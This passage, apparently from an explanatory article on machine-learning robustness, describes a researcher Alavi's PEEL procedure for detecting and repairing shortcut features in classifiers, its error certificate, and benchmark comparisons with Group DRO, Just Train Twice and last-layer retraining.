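Unequal classes reduce the tolerance further. If only 20% of patients are ill, the predictor leans towards "healthy" by the same log-odds as a shortcut that is right 80% of the time. With one uncovered shortcut, the tolerance for classifying ill patients correctly falls from 18.8% to 4.0%, and with two, even a perfect validator isn't enough to classify them correctly.

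### When one false accept is too many

The formula assumes noisy data, in which the core feature and the shortcuts are sometimes wrong. Alavi also considers training data in which the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts are always right. Suppose the validator accepts an edit that makes a diseased lung look healthy but leaves the tube in place and keeps the label "ill". Apart from the covered shortcuts, the edited image looks like one of a healthy patient with a tube. A predictor that ignores the covered shortcuts and fits the faulty edit must therefore classify a healthy patient with a tube as ill.

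With enough training, a linear predictor approaches the solution that separates the training labels by the widest margin. Alavi proves that one false accept can reduce the core feature's weight in that solution to zero if some valid edit has the opposite values of the covered shortcuts. In a simulation with one false accept among 1,000 training cases, worst-group accuracy fell to zero after 873 training steps.

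Penalising large weights prevents this because the weights needed to fit a few odd cases would increase the penalty. The simulated predictor tolerated up to 5 false accepts in 1,000 with a moderate penalty, and up to 30 with a penalty ten times as strong. Stopping training early and auditing the validator also help. Even one real training case with a misleading uncovered shortcut restores some of the core feature's weight.

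### The PEEL procedure

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL, for Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn:

1. Propose candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to held-out inputs and let a validator reject those that seem to have changed the correct answer.
3. Measure how much each type of edit changes the predictor's score on average, ignoring the direction of the change. Keep the types that change it significantly more than the strongest null edit does, after a correction for multiple tests.
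4. Audit 50 accepted edits of each remaining type. Drop the type if the upper limit for its share of false accepts exceeds 15%, which happens when at least four of the 50 are faulty.
5. Retrain the predictor on edited inputs, with a penalty for giving an input and its edited version different outputs.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new predictor, and stop when no new type of edit passes.

Testing again after retraining can expose a shortcut that the original predictor hardly used. In one run on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, adding or changing a faint striped pattern at first altered the score by 0.08, less than a null edit did. After retraining against the other three shortcuts, the same edit altered the score by 2.97.

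Measuring scores reveals dependences that counting changed decisions can miss, as in the earlier example with two shortcuts. In an experiment with eight shortcuts, a version of PEEL that counted changed decisions found nothing in three of five runs, while the version based on scores found all eight in every run.

In tests on photographs, Alavi first used slight blurring and brightness changes as null edits, which were too mild. By that standard, 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, counted as shortcuts. So did 9 of 28 edits to shortcuts that retraining had covered, which would have led a tester to report that the repair had failed. When Alavi used the harmless replacements as null edits instead, both numbers fell to zero and the real shortcuts were still detected. Alavi made this change after seeing the results, but the final choice of edits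 stayed the same in all 11 runs.

### A certificate for the repaired predictor

At the end, PEEL calculates an upper limit on the predictor's error rate on edited inputs. A predictor can be wrong on a validly edited input only if it was wrong on the original or changed its decision. Its error rate on valid edits is therefore at most its original error rate plus its flip rate on valid edits. Correcting the measured flip rate for false accepts, as in testing on pairs of inputs, gives

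$$\text{error}\;\le\;\hat e+\eta_0+\max_t\frac{\hat a_t+\eta_t}{1-\bar d_t}.$$

Here *ê* is the measured error rate on unedited cases, *â*ₜ is the flip rate on accepted edits of type *t*, and *d̄*ₜ is the audited upper limit on false accepts. The *η* terms allow for sampling error.

Suppose there is one type of edit. The predictor is wrong on 5% of 2,000 unedited cases and changes its decision on 3% of 2,000 accepted edits, and an audit of 200 edits finds no false accepts. At 95% confidence, each *η* is about 3.2% and *d̄* is about 2.0%, so the limit is

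$$0.05+0.032+\frac{0.03+0.032}{0.98}\approx 14.5\%.$$

Nearly half of this is allowance for sampling error.

The certificate assumes that the validator's decisions don't depend on the content of the case, so that the inputs with valid accepted edits are typical of all inputs. The limit held in all 200 simulations where this was true. When the validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the predictor's decision, the limit failed 98% of the time, because most of the predictor's failures were left out of the test.

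The samples must also be independent of the predictor and the choice of edits. A tester therefore can't reuse the cases or the audit that helped to find the shortcuts, and should make only one edit of a given type to each case. The auditors must make no mistakes.

Even when all these conditions hold, the certificate covers only the types of edit in the bank, one at a time or in a mixture of cases. It doesn't cover shortcuts that no edit targets, or cases where two shortcuts are misleading together. In one simulation, adding the separate effects of two edits to the original error rate gave 52%, but the predictor was wrong every time both shortcuts were misleading.

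### Results from simulations to photographs

In simulations of the linear model with 100,000 training cases, the rule for classifying groups was wrong in 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons, and all of the errors were in comparisons close to a tie. The results depended on editing every training input. If developers edited only half, covered shortcuts kept some of their influence. With three of five shortcuts covered, the highest tolerated share of false accepts fell from 24% to 6%.

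Neural networks followed the theory less exactly. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, each of the four shortcuts matched the label 95% of the time, while the animals alone allowed about 73% accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was zero without edits, averaged 6.3% when edits covered three shortcuts, and reached 70.9% when they covered all four. PEEL found all four shortcuts in every run and achieved 71.3%, compared with 60.8% when Alavi skipped the audit.

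Two predictions failed there. Groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered were predicted to keep the same accuracy, but they lost 8.5 points on average because the remaining shortcuts had been helping with animals that were hard to recognise. False accepts were predicted to cause a sharp decline, but with everything covered, worst-group accuracy fell gradually from 73.3% to 54.7% as the share of false accepts rose to 30%.

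For a more realistic test, Alavi added a watermark to the waterbird photographs as another shortcut. Covering only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

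With only the background covered, 5% false accepts reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, although Alavi had predicted a tolerance of 10%. Only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. Correcting for this lowers the predicted tolerance to 3%, which fits the results, but Alavi derived the correction after the original prediction had failed. The penalty for inconsistent outputs made false accepts more harmful, presumably because it penalizes changed outputs even when the edit has changed the bird. With 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the penalty and 96.9% without it.

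The certificate held in every test on these photographs, but it was loose. It gave limits of 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured error rates were 1.6% to 1.8%.

### Generated edits on standard benchmarks

Exact edits were possible in these experiments because Alavi had assembled the images from separate parts. For ordinary photographs, an image generator has to make the edits. A version called MD-PEEL also proposes its own candidates. It compares images the predictor misclassifies or is unsure about with those the predictor classifies most confidently, and a language model suggests how the settings in the two groups differ.

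The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious contains dog pictures in which the location is a shortcut for the breed. A dash means no exact edits existed.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Celebrities | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
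| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Retraining the last layer | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

With exact edits, PEEL did better than both methods that use group labels. Generated edits improved on ordinary training in four of the five tests, but did much worse than exact edits where both were available. This gap came mainly from the editing. When MD-PEEL chose from a library of exact edits instead, it reached 93.5% on waterbirds and 94.1% on UrbanCars, so it had found the right shortcuts.

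The generated edits rarely damaged the bird or car, but they often left the shortcut in place. Only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background, depending on the dataset and the direction of the edit, although some were meant to change something else. On the celebrity photographs, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, the audit in one run rejected the direct gender edit but kept edits involving beards and a sports stadium. In the other two runs, no edits passed, so MD-PEEL returned the original predictor.

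Alavi also tried training a network to generate the edits, using the image model CLIP to validate them. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that had altered the core feature in the cats-and-dogs data and 92% in the waterbird data. Worst-group accuracy didn't improve beyond chance variation.

In a text experiment, choosing edits carefully worked no better than using them all. A BERT classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 59.0% on HANS, a test designed so that shortcuts such as word overlap fail. MD-PEEL raised the score to 62.8%, but training with all 12 available kinds of rewriting raised it to 64.7%. MD-PEEL never confirmed word overlap or negation as shortcuts, although *UNMASK* had confirmed both in the same kind of classifier.

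### What other repairs require

Group DRO requires the value of the shortcut for every training case. A related method, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to cases that an earlier model got wrong, so it requires group labels only for the validation data used to choose its settings. On UrbanCars, Alavi found that Just Train Twice reduced the accuracy lost to a misleading background from 8.3 points to 1.2 but increased the accuracy lost to a misleading object from 10.1 to 16.4.

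Retraining the last layer needs less labelling, because a network may recognise the core feature without giving it enough weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on photographs in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. They therefore retrain only that layer, using a small set in which the groups are equally common. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that someone has to supply such a set, free of the spurious correlation.

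The method also fails if the network never learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, whereas the cats-and-dogs networks were trained from scratch. A version of PEEL that retrained only the last layer of those networks reached 19.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and improved worst-group accuracy by retraining a classifier on features from all layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that early layers contribute most to encoding the spurious feature and later layers contribute most to losing the core feature.

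| Repair | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | Group labels for all training cases |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for validation cases |
| Retraining the last layer | A small set with equally common groups, and a network that has learned the core feature |
| PEEL | Edits that change the shortcuts, a validator and an audit |

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) proposes a repair that needs neither group labels nor training cases in which the shortcut is misleading. The method represents each image as a list of numbers, ideally one for each independent property. During training, it adds the most noise to the numbers that correlate most strongly with the label, so the classifier learns to depend less on them. This assumes that shortcuts predict the label better than core features do. In the two stories about coloured digits that produce identical data, colour matches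 the label more often than shape does, so the method would add more noise to colour even in the story where colour is the core feature.
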